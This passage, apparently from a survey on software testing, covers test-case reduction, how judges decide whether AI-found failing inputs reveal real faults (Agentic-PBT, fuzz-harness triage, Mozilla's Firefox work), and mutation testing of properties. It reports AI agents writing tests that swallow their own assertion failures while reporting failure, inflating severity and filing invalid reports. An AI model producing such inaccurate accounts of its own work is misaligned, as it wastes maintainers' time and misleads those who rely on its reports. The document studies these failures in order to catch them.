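Hypothesis did much worse on the C programs, partly because the generator, Csmith, adds standard code to every program. Csmith's smallest possible output is 410 bytes, and Hypothesis can't go below that. But Csmith avoids undefined behaviour (operations for which the C standard prescribes no result), so Hypothesis's reduced programs avoid it too. For wrong-result faults, the other two reducers needed a separate check to reject programs with undefined behaviour, because the C standard allows any result from them.

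### Programs as inputs

C-Reduce, which John Regehr and colleagues published in 2012, is the standard reducer for C programs. As *Easing Maintenance of Academic Static Analyzers* (2024) explains, the user supplies the failing file and a shell script that decides whether a smaller version still shows the problem. For a compiler crash, the script can be very short:

```sh
#!/bin/sh
gcc -O2 -c file.c 2>&1 | grep -q "internal compiler error"
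```

C-Reduce makes language-specific changes, such as removing an unused function or replacing a call with the body of the function it calls. It runs the script after each change to decide whether to keep it. The script has to check for the right message, because if it only checked that compilation had failed, C-Reduce would soon introduce a syntax error and keep reducing that broken program instead.

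C-Reduce applies a fixed set of changes, whereas a language model can look for changes that suit a particular program. *Semantic-aware and Self-improving Program Reduction via Agentic Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents PROJ, a reducer in which a model proposes each edit and ordinary code runs the check. In one program that exposed a Clang fault, the model identified a condition that was redundant because it tested whether a variable was nonzero and the variable was always 165. PROJ reduced the program to 49 tokens (words and symbols), compared with 68 for C-Reduce.

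On 30 C programs, PROJ's results averaged 82 tokens and C-Reduce's averaged 135. C-Reduce did better on three of the programs. PROJ cost about 5.5 cents per program with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Since PROJ accepts an edit only if the check confirms that the failure remains, a mistake in the model's reasoning wastes only a test run, provided the check also rejects invalid programs.

A model shortens a failing input much more reliably by writing a script to do it than by writing the shorter input itself. *Input Reduction Enhanced LLM-based Program Repair* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 200 faulty solutions to programming-contest problems. When asked directly for a shorter failing input, Qwen-Plus succeeded in 40% of cases. When it wrote a script that applied ddmin to the problem's input format, the script succeeded in 95%. The direct method also cost far more, because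 the model had to read the original inputs, which had a median size of over a megabyte.

### When reduction finds a different fault

If the interestingness test accepts every crash, a reducer can start with one fault and finish with another. *Automatic Test-Case Reduction in Proof Assistants* (2022) calls this slippage and treats it as one of the main challenges in building a reducer for the proof assistant Coq. Zeller had observed it earlier with random inputs that crashed NROFF, a UNIX text formatter. When any crash counted, ddmin reduced 1,000 characters to about three, but the reduced input crashed NROFF in a different way. When the crash also had to have the original backtrace (the list of functions active when the program crashed), about 55 characters remained.

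The remedy is to choose a signature for the failure, such as a backtrace or an error message, and reject inputs whose failure doesn't match it. A strict signature can require many more runs. The NROFF reduction took 55 runs without the backtrace and 3,547 with it. Zeller warns that an extremely precise signature, such as the entire contents of memory, would make nearly all of the original input necessary.

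Wrong results are harder to tell apart than crashes. If `qsort` mishandled negative numbers as well as losing elements, both faults could make the same assertion fail on the same line. A critic can make the signature more specific, for instance by requiring the output to be shorter than the input. The fault that loses elements meets that requirement, but the other may not.

Slippage between two real faults is harmless if the judge only wants to know whether the property holds, because either input disproves it. It does more damage if the critic's explanation describes the first fault while its input triggers the second. Slippage to an invalid input is worst, because the judge would correctly dismiss the report even though the original input had exposed a real fault. The critic should therefore keep the original failing input and rerun it after the developers fix the fault that the small one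 triggers.

### Duplicates and flaky failures

A long search often triggers the same fault thousands of times. The quickest way to group the failures is by a signature such as the crash location, but one fault can crash a program in several places, and two faults can crash it in the same place. Reduction often makes duplicates obvious. For example, different lists that fail because `qsort` mishandles repeated elements can all shrink to `[0, 0]`. Trail of Bits' *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About Test-Case Reduction* (2019) notes that people often can't recognise a duplicate, or even tell whether a failure is a bug, before simplifying the input.

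Local minima make this kind of grouping less reliable. The inputs (5, 6, 5) and (0, 4, 0) look like they come from two different faults, although they came from the same test. A stronger check is to repair one fault and rerun the other failing inputs. Those that now pass probably had the same cause.

Flaky failures, which don't occur on every run, cause a reducer to reject candidates that can still trigger the fault. If the fault occurs on half of runs, a reducer that tests each candidate once will wrongly reject half of these candidates and stop too early. Testing each candidate up to five times, and accepting it after any failure, lowers the share wrongly rejected to $0.5^5$, or about 3%, but the reduction can take up to five times as long.

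Because a reducer tries thousands of candidates, it may also accept one that fails only 1% of the time. The judge would then probably run the critic's small input once, see nothing wrong and dismiss the report. Before submitting a flaky failure, the critic should run the final input many times and state how often it failed.

### What reduction leaves unchanged

A reducer can only remove things that the test treats as input. Zeller applied ddmin to GCC's command-line options, treating each option as an element. Turning on all 31 optimisation options in the manual stopped the compiler crash, and ddmin took seven runs to find one option that prevented the crash and seven more to find a second. He also took a recording of 95 user actions that crashed the Mozilla browser and reduced it to three actions. A reducer can therefore shrink configuration and history if the critic has recorded them in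 a form that the test can replay.

Reduction shrinks only the input. If a fault appears only with one version of a library, or in a database that has accumulated years of records, the judge has to recreate those conditions even if the final query is a single line.

Shrinking the input doesn't shrink the code, so anyone who wants to know why `[0, 0]` fails still has to find the faulty lines, perhaps in a large project.

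### What a small input gives the judge

Running a program is as easy on a million numbers as on two, but a small input makes it easier to check afterwards that the input is valid and to work out the right answer by hand.

A smaller input also leaves fewer steps to trace. On the original eight-element list, the faulty `qsort` runs 15 times, counting the initial call, and drops the second 7 partway through. On `[0, 0]`, it runs three times and drops the second 0 in the first call.

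The small input also hints at the cause, but it can mislead. From `[0, 0]` alone, a developer might suspect that zero is the problem. But `[1, 1]` also fails and `[0, 1]` passes, which suggests that the cause is the repeated value. *Causal Testing* (2018) describes a method that gives developers passing and failing inputs that differ as little as possible. Similarly, a variant of delta debugging shrinks the failing input while enlarging a passing one until they differ by a single element.

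There is little direct evidence on how much reducing inputs helps with debugging. MacIver and Donaldson describe the effect as hard to quantify, so they measured the size of the reduced input and the computation needed to produce it. Zhou and colleagues also measured size and computation, but they note that compiler developers often reduce submitted programs further by hand, which suggests that developers find the extra reduction worth their time.

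Yang, Ren and colleagues measured how reducing failing inputs affects models that repair programs. Four models received each of the 200 faulty contest solutions with no failing input, the full failing input, or a reduced one. The table shows how many faults they repaired within ten attempts.

| Model | No failing input | Full input | Reduced input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 8.5% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
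| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 20.0% | 19.0% | 25.5% |
| Qwen-Plus | 59.0% | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.5% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

Every model repaired more faults with the reduced input than with the full one, and no model repaired more with the full input than with none. But the differences were small for the stronger models. DeepSeek-V3 repaired only one more fault with a reduced input than with no failing input. The paper's headline improvement of 53.8% comes from GLM-4-9B, which went from 13 repaired faults to 20.

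The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length. Prompts with the unreduced input averaged only about 31 KB, although the median input was over a megabyte, so many of them must have contained only part of the input. Reduction may have helped partly because the whole counterexample then fit in the prompt. The models are also old, with training data that ends no later than June 2024, and newer ones may handle long inputs better.

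Repairing a program is also a different task from judging a claim about it. A weak judge that can run the program may gain less from a short input than these models did, because running the program already shows what it does, but the judge may gain more if it has to work out the expected output by hand.

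## How a judge decides whether a failing input shows a real fault

A judge who reruns the critic's input and sees it fail must still decide whether the program is at fault. Agentic-PBT's reports include scripts that reproduce the failures, yet nearly half of the reports that people checked by hand were wrong.

### How often the reports are right

Maaz and colleagues chose 15 packages from Python's standard library, 15 well-known third-party packages, and 70 at random from the 5,000 most downloaded. Their agent, which used Claude Opus 4.1, went through 933 modules in about 137 hours and wrote 984 reports. This cost $5,474, or $5.56 per report.

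The researchers had Opus 4.1 score every report and drew 50 at random from the top-scoring 80%. Two researchers judged each of the 50 independently, then settled disagreements by discussion. They judged 56% valid (95% confidence interval 42% to 70%) and 32% both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers (19% to 45%).

The two reviewers often disagreed at first. Their agreement had a kappa of only 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance. If each had accepted half of the reports, this would mean they agreed on about 66% of them, compared with 50% by chance. They had runnable scripts, so they probably disagreed more about what the programs should have done than about what the programs did.

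The researchers then wrote a second rubric, and Opus 4.1 gave 21 reports full marks on it. Of these, 18 were valid and 17 were worth reporting. A judge with little time could use such scores to decide what to read first, but nobody knows how many lower-scoring reports describe real faults.

At $5.56 per report, with 56% of the sampled reports valid, each valid fault cost $9.93 to find. Maaz and colleagues call this an upper bound because developers who know their code could choose better targets. But their sample left out the lowest-scoring fifth of the reports. If none of those were valid, only 45% of all reports would be valid, and each valid fault would cost about $12.40. Neither cost includes the reviewers' time.

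A judge can sort the real faults from the rest by asking five questions.

| Question | Typical false alarm | What the code's defender could reply |
|---|---|---|
| Does the failure reproduce? | It depends on the critic's machine or an old version | "It works here." |
| Is the input valid? | No real caller would pass it | "Callers have to check that first." |
| Does the documentation promise the property? | The critic guessed the promise from a name or from general knowledge | "We meant it to work that way." |
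| Is the fault in the program? | The harness misuses the library | "You called it wrongly." |
| Does it matter? | The fault is real but affects nobody | "Nobody will ever do that." |

### Does the failure reproduce?

The judge should rerun the failing input on a machine the critic hasn't used, with a fresh copy of the current release. This rules out leftover files, altered code and faults the developers have already fixed. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (2026), Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic describe doing this for the first fault Claude Opus 4.6 found in Firefox, a memory error it reported after 20 minutes. One researcher confirmed it in a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox release, and two others also checked it before they filed a report.

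A critic's script can depend on the machine it was written on in ways that are easy to overlook. In three of the five Agentic-PBT reports that Maaz and colleagues published in full, the script first adds a directory on the researchers' own server to Python's package search path. Python would load the copy of the package installed there when the script runs on that server, but the line does nothing on other computers, where the directory doesn't exist. The judge should delete the line and install the package afresh.

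If the program's output is random, the script also needs a fixed seed. The agent's script for `numpy.random.wald` sets the seed to 42, draws 1,000 samples and counts the negative ones, so anyone with the same version of NumPy should get the same count.

The judge should run both the script and the critic's test, because they can disagree. In the report on python-dateutil's `easter` function, the test wraps its assertions in code that catches and ignores every exception, including failed assertions, so it can never fail. The agent still reported that the test failed on the input 2480. The separate script does print the dates that the agent objected to, which a judge who ran only the test would have missed. Running the script alone would not have revealed that the test was worthless.

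If the developers reply that they can't reproduce the failure, the critic needs to supply the exact version, operating system and seed. Without these, neither side can tell whether the developers have fixed the fault or merely failed to trigger it.

### Is the input valid?

Validity is easiest to judge when the input comes from outside the program. A web browser must handle any page, so a page that corrupts its memory is a counterexample, however strange it is. An internal function may rely on other functions to prepare its arguments, and a harness that calls it directly can pass arguments it would never receive in normal use.

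*FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from LibRaw, a library that reads camera files. The function `crxDecodePlane` takes a pointer to a complete image record and uses it without checking it. A generated harness instead passed it up to 2,048 random bytes, and the function crashed when it tried to read fields that weren't there. In normal use, another function builds the record first, so the crash doesn't show that any camera file could cause a failure.

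OSS-Fuzz-Gen targets functions that existing harnesses rarely reach. On 1,555 functions, it produced 4,835 crashes, and its own triage attributed 70% of them to the harness. Amusuo and colleagues tried two ways to reduce these false alarms, both using Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The first approach was to prevent these crashes. An agent read the target function and the code that calls it, then listed the conditions a harness must meet, such as which function has to create the image record. With this list, 63% of harnesses met every condition, up from 39%, but the number of crashes fell by only about 5%. In a sample of 20 remaining crashes, 12 occurred in functions the agent had not analysed.

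The second was to examine each crash afterwards. If the first triage attributed a crash to a fault in the program, another agent traced the calls back to the program's entry points and decided whether any of them could lead to the failing input. It rejected 1,696 of 2,785 crashes, or 61%. That would save maintainers a lot of work if the agent was right, but the researchers read 20 of its analyses and considered only 10 reliable. In five of the other 10, the agent misidentified where the crash occurred.

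Amusuo and colleagues also ran this agent three times on each of 200 crashes, and it reached the same verdict every time on 68% of them. Of these consistent verdicts, 130 were that the crash could not happen in practice, and only six were that it could. They treat consistency as a sign of accuracy, but an agent that rejected every crash would also be perfectly consistent, so we can learn little from these numbers about how many real faults it wrongly rejected.

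Some of the inconsistent verdicts came from real uncertainty about how people use the code. In one case, the code crashed only if a user set a variable to zero. In one run the judge concluded that users could do that, and in another it assumed that they never would.

The agent's verdict on a crash in FlexBuffers, a data format with a C++ library, shows why the choice of entry point matters. The function `GetRoot` reads the last two bytes of a buffer without checking the buffer's length, so it crashes on a one-byte buffer. The agent dismissed the crash because the command-line program `flatc` checks the buffer before calling `GetRoot`. Amusuo and colleagues agree with the verdict but also call the missing check a bug. The verdict is right for `flatc`, but other programs can call `GetRoot` too, and one that skipped the check would crash. The library's developers could reply that callers must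 check untrusted data themselves, in which case the judge should ask where that requirement is documented.

A critic can most convincingly show that a failing input is valid by causing the failure through a public entry point. If it can't do this, it should at least name the caller that could pass such a value. A defender who calls the input impossible should be able to point to the line of code that rules it out.

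### Does the documentation promise the property?

The negative samples from NumPy's Wald sampler clearly show a real fault. The input that produced them, a mean of 100 million, is unusual, but the docstring sets no upper limit. Samples cannot be negative under the definition of the distribution, which NumPy's developers did not choose and could not reinterpret.

The agent's own output contained the evidence against the Easter report, which had looked just as clear. For the year 2480, the Julian method returned 19 April and the Orthodox method returned 5 May, which is a Sunday. These dates are 16 days apart, which will be the gap between the Julian and Gregorian calendars that year, so the two methods had returned the same day in different calendars.

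The agent had also called the May date a fault on the grounds that Easter cannot fall later than 25 April. That is true of Western Easter, but Orthodox Easter fell on 5 May in 2024. The agent's proposed patch would have made the function stop with an error whenever the date was not a Sunday in March or April, so a judge who applied it and asked for the 2024 Orthodox date would have got an error instead of the correct answer. A judge can quickly check whether a critic has understood the code by trying its proposed fix on a few known cases.

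No test can show whether the class `LookupDict` in Requests should behave like a dictionary, since that depends on what its developers intended. A search of the project's issue tracker would have turned up the 2022 complaint and the maintainer's answer. Maaz and colleagues list such ambiguity among the main limitations of their method, and they expect developers who know the code to resolve it more easily than outsiders.

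A critic can also find a real fault by testing a property that the code doesn't guarantee. The function `item_hash`, in a tool for Amazon's CloudFormation service, computes a short fingerprint of a value. The agent tested whether different lists always have different fingerprints, and found that all lists have the same one. This happens because the code makes the common Python mistake of using the return value of `.sort()`, which sorts a list in place and returns `None`.

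The attempt to sort suggests that the developers wanted the fingerprint to ignore order. With the agent's repair, `[0, 1]` and `[1, 0]` would therefore still have the same fingerprint, and the agent's test would still fail. The stated property is too strong, but the original code also gives `[1, 2, 3]` and `[4, 5, 6]` the same fingerprint, which hardly anyone would defend. A judge who checked only the property would have dismissed the report. It is better to ask whether the output on this particular input is acceptable, and to treat the general property as the critic's explanation of why it isn't.

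When the documentation supports both readings, the maintainers have to decide. A report may be useful even if they reject it. For example, the maintainers of python-dateutil rejected the Easter report but agreed that the function's behaviour was confusing.

### Is the fault in the program or the harness?

In C and C++, a mistake in the harness can cause a crash deep inside the library, because the library uses the sizes and pointers it receives without checking them. Lyu and colleagues describe a harness for the video library libaom that chose between two image formats, I420 and I444. Both store an image as one plane of brightness values and two of colour values. In I420, each colour plane has a quarter as many values as the brightness plane, and in I444 it has the same number. The harness always reserved only enough memory for I420, even when it chose I444. For an I444 image of 16 by 16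 pixels, libaom would treat each colour plane as 256 bytes long, but the harness would have reserved only 64.

AddressSanitizer reported that libaom had read past the end of a buffer, six calls below the function that the harness had called. Anyone who looked only at the call stack would have suspected libaom. Reading the called function's documentation would not have exposed the harness's mistake either, because the rule about plane sizes is in the description of the image formats. To find the mistake, the judge has to stop the program at the crash and compare the image's format with the memory allocated for it.

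FuzzAgent uses a debugger to decide whether a failing input shows a real fault. Lyu and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of three earlier systems, and checked by hand each crash that a system had attributed to a library.

| System | Crashes attributed to the library | Real faults | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzAgent | 128 | 102 | 20% |
| PromptFuzz | 89 | 5 | 94% |
| ProteusFuzz | 439 | 4 | 99% |
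| PromeFuzz | 316 | 1 | 99.7% |

FuzzAgent's developers ran the comparison and judged the crashes themselves, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the gap is too large to dismiss. PromeFuzz uses a model to judge each crash from the list of calls and summaries of the documentation. In 76% of its errors, the answer depended on values that existed only while the program was running.

Of FuzzAgent's 26 false alarms, 12 occurred because the agent didn't find the relevant rule in the documentation, and 8 because it drew the wrong conclusion from the evidence. The researchers also accepted the other six in their own review and withdrew them only after hearing from the maintainers. A newer model, GLM-5.2, correctly rejected 14 of the 20 false alarms that the researchers had caught. That test included no real faults, so it doesn't show how many of those GLM-5.2 would wrongly reject.

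Yang and colleagues found three main causes for the 43 false crashes in their campaign. Some harnesses called functions before the library was in the right state. Others mismanaged memory, for example by freeing an object that the library still owned. The rest passed invalid arguments, such as the wrong buffer size. The proportion of false crashes varied so much between libraries that a critic's record on one is a poor guide to its record on another. In liblouis, four of five crashes were real, whereas in libtiff only one of 12 was, and in libpcap none of nine.

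QuartetFuzz, the system presented in Sheng and Huang's *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026), checks the harness before anyone runs it. The harness must have correct logic, follow the library's rules for calling functions, respect the program's security boundaries and start from a suitable entry point. The checks for the first two requirements prevented 58 crashes that would have been false alarms.

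The judge can often tell whether a fault is real by trying to reproduce it without the harness. Seven faults in libaom also appear in the library's own command-line tools, so the generated harness can't be their cause. If no such tool exists, the judge can ask for a short program that calls only public functions, and check each call against the manual.

A test may also change the program. Firefox displays web pages in a restricted process, and some tests simulate an attacker who has already taken control of it. For these tests, Mozilla lets the model modify Firefox's source code, provided that the modified code runs only in the restricted process. The judge has to read the changes as well as the input, because a change to code that runs outside that process would make the result meaningless.

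### Does it matter?

Of Agentic-PBT's reports, 56% were valid and 32% were worth sending to a maintainer. This suggests that about two in five of the valid reports described faults too minor to send.

A fault's importance depends on its consequences and on how much work it takes to fix. The function `slice_dictionary`, in a toolkit for Amazon's Lambda service, should split a dictionary into chunks. Given two entries and a chunk size of 1, it returned the first entry twice and omitted the second, so anyone who relied on it would have lost data. A fault in the Tokenizers library only left the closing parenthesis off a colour code in a visualisation, but the fix was a single character. The maintainers of both projects accepted the reports and merged fixes.

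The judge should check the critic's claims about a fault's importance separately from whether the fault is real. The agent rated the `item_hash` fault as high severity and added that it would be a critical vulnerability if anyone used the function for security, but it didn't name anyone who did. An example of affected code would have been better evidence than the rating.

Mozilla uses a simpler rule for security faults in Firefox. According to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, it usually rates a fault by its symptoms and does not try to build an attack. If AddressSanitizer reports certain kinds of memory error that ordinary browsing could trigger, Mozilla assumes that a determined attacker could exploit the fault and rates it as high severity. This will overrate some faults, but it avoids dismissing a dangerous one just because nobody has yet worked out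 how to exploit it. It also means the judge doesn't have to predict whether a fault can be exploited, which is difficult.

### Unfounded reports and the Firefox reports

Before 2026, open-source maintainers mostly knew AI-written security reports as a nuisance. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of the security reports curl had received that year looked like AI slop. Only about 5% of all the reports described real vulnerabilities. At the end of January 2026, the curl project stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports, hoping to remove an incentive to send bad ones.

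Mozilla explains that anyone can quickly prompt a model to find a "problem" in some code, but a maintainer needs much more time to show that the problem doesn't exist. Google's *From finding to fixing reducing maintainer burden with automated patches* makes the same complaint about scanners that rely entirely on AI agents, because they raise many false alarms that developers have to investigate and try to reproduce. A critic takes on some of this work when it supplies an input that is supposed to fail, because the maintainer can discard the report as soon as the input turns out not to.

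The reports Anthropic sent Mozilla in early 2026 included such inputs. According to Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team*, the minimal test cases let its security team quickly verify and reproduce each fault. Mozilla's engineers began committing fixes within hours. Ben Asher and colleagues write that the Firefox team also valued the detailed demonstrations of each fault and the proposed patches.

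Anthropic's researchers at first checked every fault by hand. While they were confirming the first one, Claude found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. After Mozilla had seen a few of the checked reports, it asked for the rest in bulk, without individual checks. This was practical because Mozilla could run the inputs itself, whereas a maintainer who received unchecked prose in bulk would have had to read all of it.

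Claude scanned nearly 6,000 C++ files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports to Mozilla. Mozilla counted 22 security vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity, and 90 other bugs. These total 112, so Mozilla apparently accepted nearly every report as a bug of some kind. Many of the less serious bugs were failed assertions of the sort fuzzers also find, but Claude also found kinds of logic error that fuzzers had missed.

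This is a much better record than Agentic-PBT's 56%, and the model was newer, but the task was also easier to judge. Any web page is a valid input to a browser, and no page should be able to corrupt its memory, so a crash leaves the judge little to decide. If a calendar library returns a date that looks wrong, the judge still has to decide whether the input was valid and whether the date is actually wrong.

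Mozilla then built its own system on top of its existing fuzzing infrastructure. It had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to read risky code and point out vulnerabilities, but there were too many false alarms to do this on a large scale. In the new system, the model writes and runs test cases, so it can discard suspected bugs that it fails to reproduce. In the basic prompt, Mozilla tells the model that a certain part of the code contains a bug and asks it to find the bug and build a test case. A model that only had to describe a bug might respond to this prompt by inventing one, but an invented bug is unlikely to produce a failing test.

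Engineers first watched the system work and adjusted its prompts. They then ran many copies on separate virtual machines, each assigned to one file. The rest of the pipeline removes duplicates, tracks and rates the faults, and gets the fixes into a release. Mozilla considers this part specific to each project, and its staff refined it with the engineers who received the reports.

The system used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 of the security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its releases in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

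| Source of the security bugs fixed in April 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| The same pipeline with other models | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

The three approximate figures come from Mozilla's statement that the remaining 111 bugs split roughly into thirds. The table doesn't give a false-alarm rate, because Mozilla counts only the bugs it fixed, not the reports it rejected. It also doesn't show that the models are better than fuzzers in general, because fuzzers had already been testing Firefox for many years.

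More than 100 people contributed code to fix the confirmed faults, and others reviewed and tested the patches and managed the releases.

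## How a judge tells whether a property checks enough

When a critic's test passes, the judge has no failing input to rerun. The program may be correct, or the test may be too weak to notice the fault. This test of the faulty `qsort` has only one of the two assertions in the earlier version:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_order(xs):
    ys = qsort(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))   # ordered
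```

Without the permutation assertion, the test passes however many lists Hypothesis draws, because an output such as `[1, 3]` for `[3, 1, 3]` is ordered. Putting the assertion back makes the test fail. Vikram, Sunshine and colleagues (2023) use nearly the same test of Python's `sorted` as their introductory example in *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* and point out the same gap.

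A property that is too weak causes no failure, so nobody has a reason to look at it, whereas somebody will investigate the false alarm from a property that is too strong.

### Tests that cannot fail

Each of these four checks passes on the faulty `qsort`:

```python
ys = qsort(xs)

if len(xs) > 1000:                       # 1. almost never true
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)

assert isinstance(ys, list)              # 2. true of any list

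assert ys == qsort(xs)                   # 3. expected value from the same code

try:
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)
except Exception:                        # 4. catches the failed assertion too
    pass
```

The first check contains the right assertion but almost never runs it, because the lists Hypothesis generates by default are much shorter than the condition requires. Logicians call a statement vacuously true if it holds only because its precondition is never met. Writing the condition with `assume` would have exposed the problem, since Hypothesis reports an error when it discards nearly every input.

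The second check would pass even if the function always returned `[]`. The third compares the faulty code with itself. Models can make the same mistake less visibly by copying the program's logic into the test. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, had models write postconditions, which are conditions on a function's result after a call. When the prompt included the function's code, more of the postconditions seemed to reimplement it.

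The fourth hides its own failure, like the Wald and Easter tests that Agentic-PBT wrote. A narrower `except` can also hide faults. In one of Vikram and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 drew the year, month and day separately and ignored any `ValueError` so that impossible dates such as 31 February would not stop the test. But the call to `isocalendar`, the function under test, was inside the same block, so the test would still have passed if `isocalendar` had raised a `ValueError` on a valid date.

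### Breaking the program on purpose

A judge can find such weaknesses without reading the test closely, by checking whether it notices faults that somebody has inserted. This is mutation testing:

1. Confirm that the test passes on the unchanged program.
2. Make copies of the program, each with one small fault. Tools such as Mutmut for Python do this automatically, for instance by changing a comparison or a return value, and a language model can do it too.
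3. Run the same test on each of these mutants. If it fails, it has detected the mutant.
4. Read the mutants that survived. Each one either behaves exactly like the original or shows something that the test doesn't check.

The table applies five mutants to a corrected `qsort`, with `>=` where the faulty version has `>`.

| Mutant | Ordered | Permutation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| `>=` becomes `>`, so repeated elements vanish | survives | detected | detected |
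| `<` becomes `<=`, so repeated elements multiply | survives | detected | detected |
| Returns `[]` for every list | survives | detected | detected |
| Joins the parts in reverse, giving descending order | detected | survives | detected |
| Puts the pivot first | detected | survives | detected |
| Mutants detected | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

These results assume a generator that draws lists with repeated elements. If the generator used `unique=True`, the first two mutants would survive even with both assertions, and the score would fall to 3 of 5, which a judge who read only the assertions would not notice.

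A mutant that crashes will fail almost any test, so the property deserves no credit for detecting it. Vikram and colleagues excluded such cases. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example from formal verification, where a tool tries to prove that a program meets its specification. A model wrote a specification for a Java function that swaps the case of a letter. The verifier OpenJML accepted the specification, although it left most results unrestricted. OpenJML also accepted an empty specification. On a mutation-based score, the model's specification got 0.36 and an exact one got 0.94, but the empty one still got 0.09 because OpenJML couldn't prove an unrelated range check in one mutant. A judge can measure this unearned credit by removing all the assertions from a test and running it on the same mutants.

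If the program is too large to edit with confidence, the judge can alter its output instead. Vikram and colleagues define a property mutant as

$$f'(x) = mut(f(x))$$

where $f$ is the original function and $mut$ damages its result. For `qsort`, `lambda xs: qsort(xs)[:-1]` drops the last element, and the order-only test passes on it. The change takes one line even if $f$ calls a million lines of code.

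### Looking at the inputs

Pytest reports a passing test with a line such as "1 passed", which reveals nothing about the inputs. QuickCheck has had functions for labelling inputs since its first version, and it prints the share of inputs with each label. Hypothesis has a similar function, `event`:

```python
event(f"has a repeat: {len(set(xs)) < len(xs)}")
```

Running pytest with the option `--hypothesis-show-statistics` then prints how many inputs had a repeated element. If none did, the passing test provides no evidence about repeated elements. *Properties for the People* (Pierce, 2026) presents Tyche, a tool that displays the distribution of generated inputs inside the VS Code editor.

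The judge can take the labels from the documentation, one for each option or special case it mentions. For the PostgreSQL test, these would include each kind of `EXCLUDE` clause. Labelling the inputs that satisfy the precondition is also useful, because it immediately exposes a vacuous test.

### Known implementations and wrong answers

A good test of sorting should pass on Python's `sorted` and fail on obviously wrong functions. The easiest to try are trivial ones, such as a function that always returns `[]` or one that returns its input unchanged. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, inspected a random sample of specifications that models had translated between formal languages and found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. Some had lost conditions in translation, and others were already incomplete in the human-written original.

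Testing a property against old faults from a project's history is a more realistic check. A useful property fails on the faulty version and passes on the repaired one, as in PBT-Bench. Endres and colleagues tested model-written postconditions on 525 faults from real Java projects, and the postconditions caught 64 of them.

The judge can also test the property without the program by looking for wrong outputs that the property accepts. For the input `[0, 0]`, the property "the output is ordered" accepts `[0]`, `[]` and `[5]`. If the property also requires the output to be a permutation of the input, it accepts only `[0, 0]`. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) automates this check by using random testing to look for a second output that the specification accepts for the same input. It also checks that the specification accepts known valid inputs and their correct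 outputs.

In less than a day on a laptop, these checks found 13 problems in VERINA and 18 in CLEVER, two published benchmarks of formal specifications. An AI prover helped find three more in VERINA. In 28 of the 34 cases, the specification allowed wrong outputs. But a specification that allows more than one output isn't always weak, because some problems have several correct answers. For example, there may be more than one shortest route between two places. Random testing missed three specifications that wrongly restricted the output in edge cases, because the available test cases happened to satisfy the restrictions.

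*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) uses a model to generate valid inputs paired with wrong outputs. A good specification should reject these pairs. The model is in effect a second critic, searching for a counterexample to the claim that the first critic's property is strong enough.

### Properties written independently

A judge can also ask another model or person to write properties from the same documentation without seeing the critic's. If the code passes the critic's properties but fails the second set, either the critic's properties are too weak or the second set is based on a misreading of the documentation.

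Sometimes the documentation is ambiguous. Endres and colleagues describe a function that should remove duplicates from a list, but its docstring doesn't say whether to keep one copy of each repeated number or none. GPT-4 wrote one postcondition for each reading. The first requires the result to contain as many different numbers as the input, and the second requires every number in the result to occur exactly once in the input.

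For `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`, the first property requires the result to contain four different numbers, and the second forbids the 2. The programmer wanted `[1, 3, 4]`, so only the second is correct. It is still weak, because an empty list also satisfies it.

Asking the same model again helps mainly because a later attempt may be strong enough by itself. In the same study, when the prompt asked for complete postconditions and showed only the description, 35% of GPT-4's postconditions detected every mutant. With ten attempts per problem, at least one postcondition detected every mutant for 61.6% of the problems. Combining all the correct postconditions for each problem raised this only to 62.2%. A different model might add more, but the study didn't test that.

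### How strong are the properties that models write?

Vikram and colleagues' early tool, Proptest-AI, covered at most 21% of the documented properties. To measure this, they had GPT-4 extract five properties from the documentation of each of 40 functions and write five mutants for each property. They counted a property as covered if a valid test that passed on the original function detected at least one of its mutants.

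A high mutation score can coexist with low coverage. When GPT-4 wrote all its assertions in a single test, the usable tests detected 80% of the mutants they ran on, compared with 52% when it listed the properties first and wrote a test for each. But so few of the single tests were usable that they covered only 7% of the properties, while the other method covered 20.5%. The list of properties needs checking too. One of the paper's example mutants reverses the output of `numpy.cumsum`, which computes running totals, to violate the property that the totals never decrease, but they can decrease if the input contains a negative number.

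Endres and colleagues labelled 900 of GPT-4's postconditions by the kinds of conditions they contained, and many contained several kinds. The mutants in the last column came from a model's failed attempts to solve the problem.

| Kind of condition | Example | Share of postconditions | Mutants detected on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | `isinstance(return_val, int)` | 47% | 14% |
| Numeric bound | `return_val >= 0` | 31% | 23% |
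| Property of a container | `len(return_val) > len(input_val)` | 27% | 45% |
| Implication | `return_val == False if 'A' not in string` | 13% | 58% |
| Numeric equality | `return_val[0] == 2 * input_val` | 18% | 82% |

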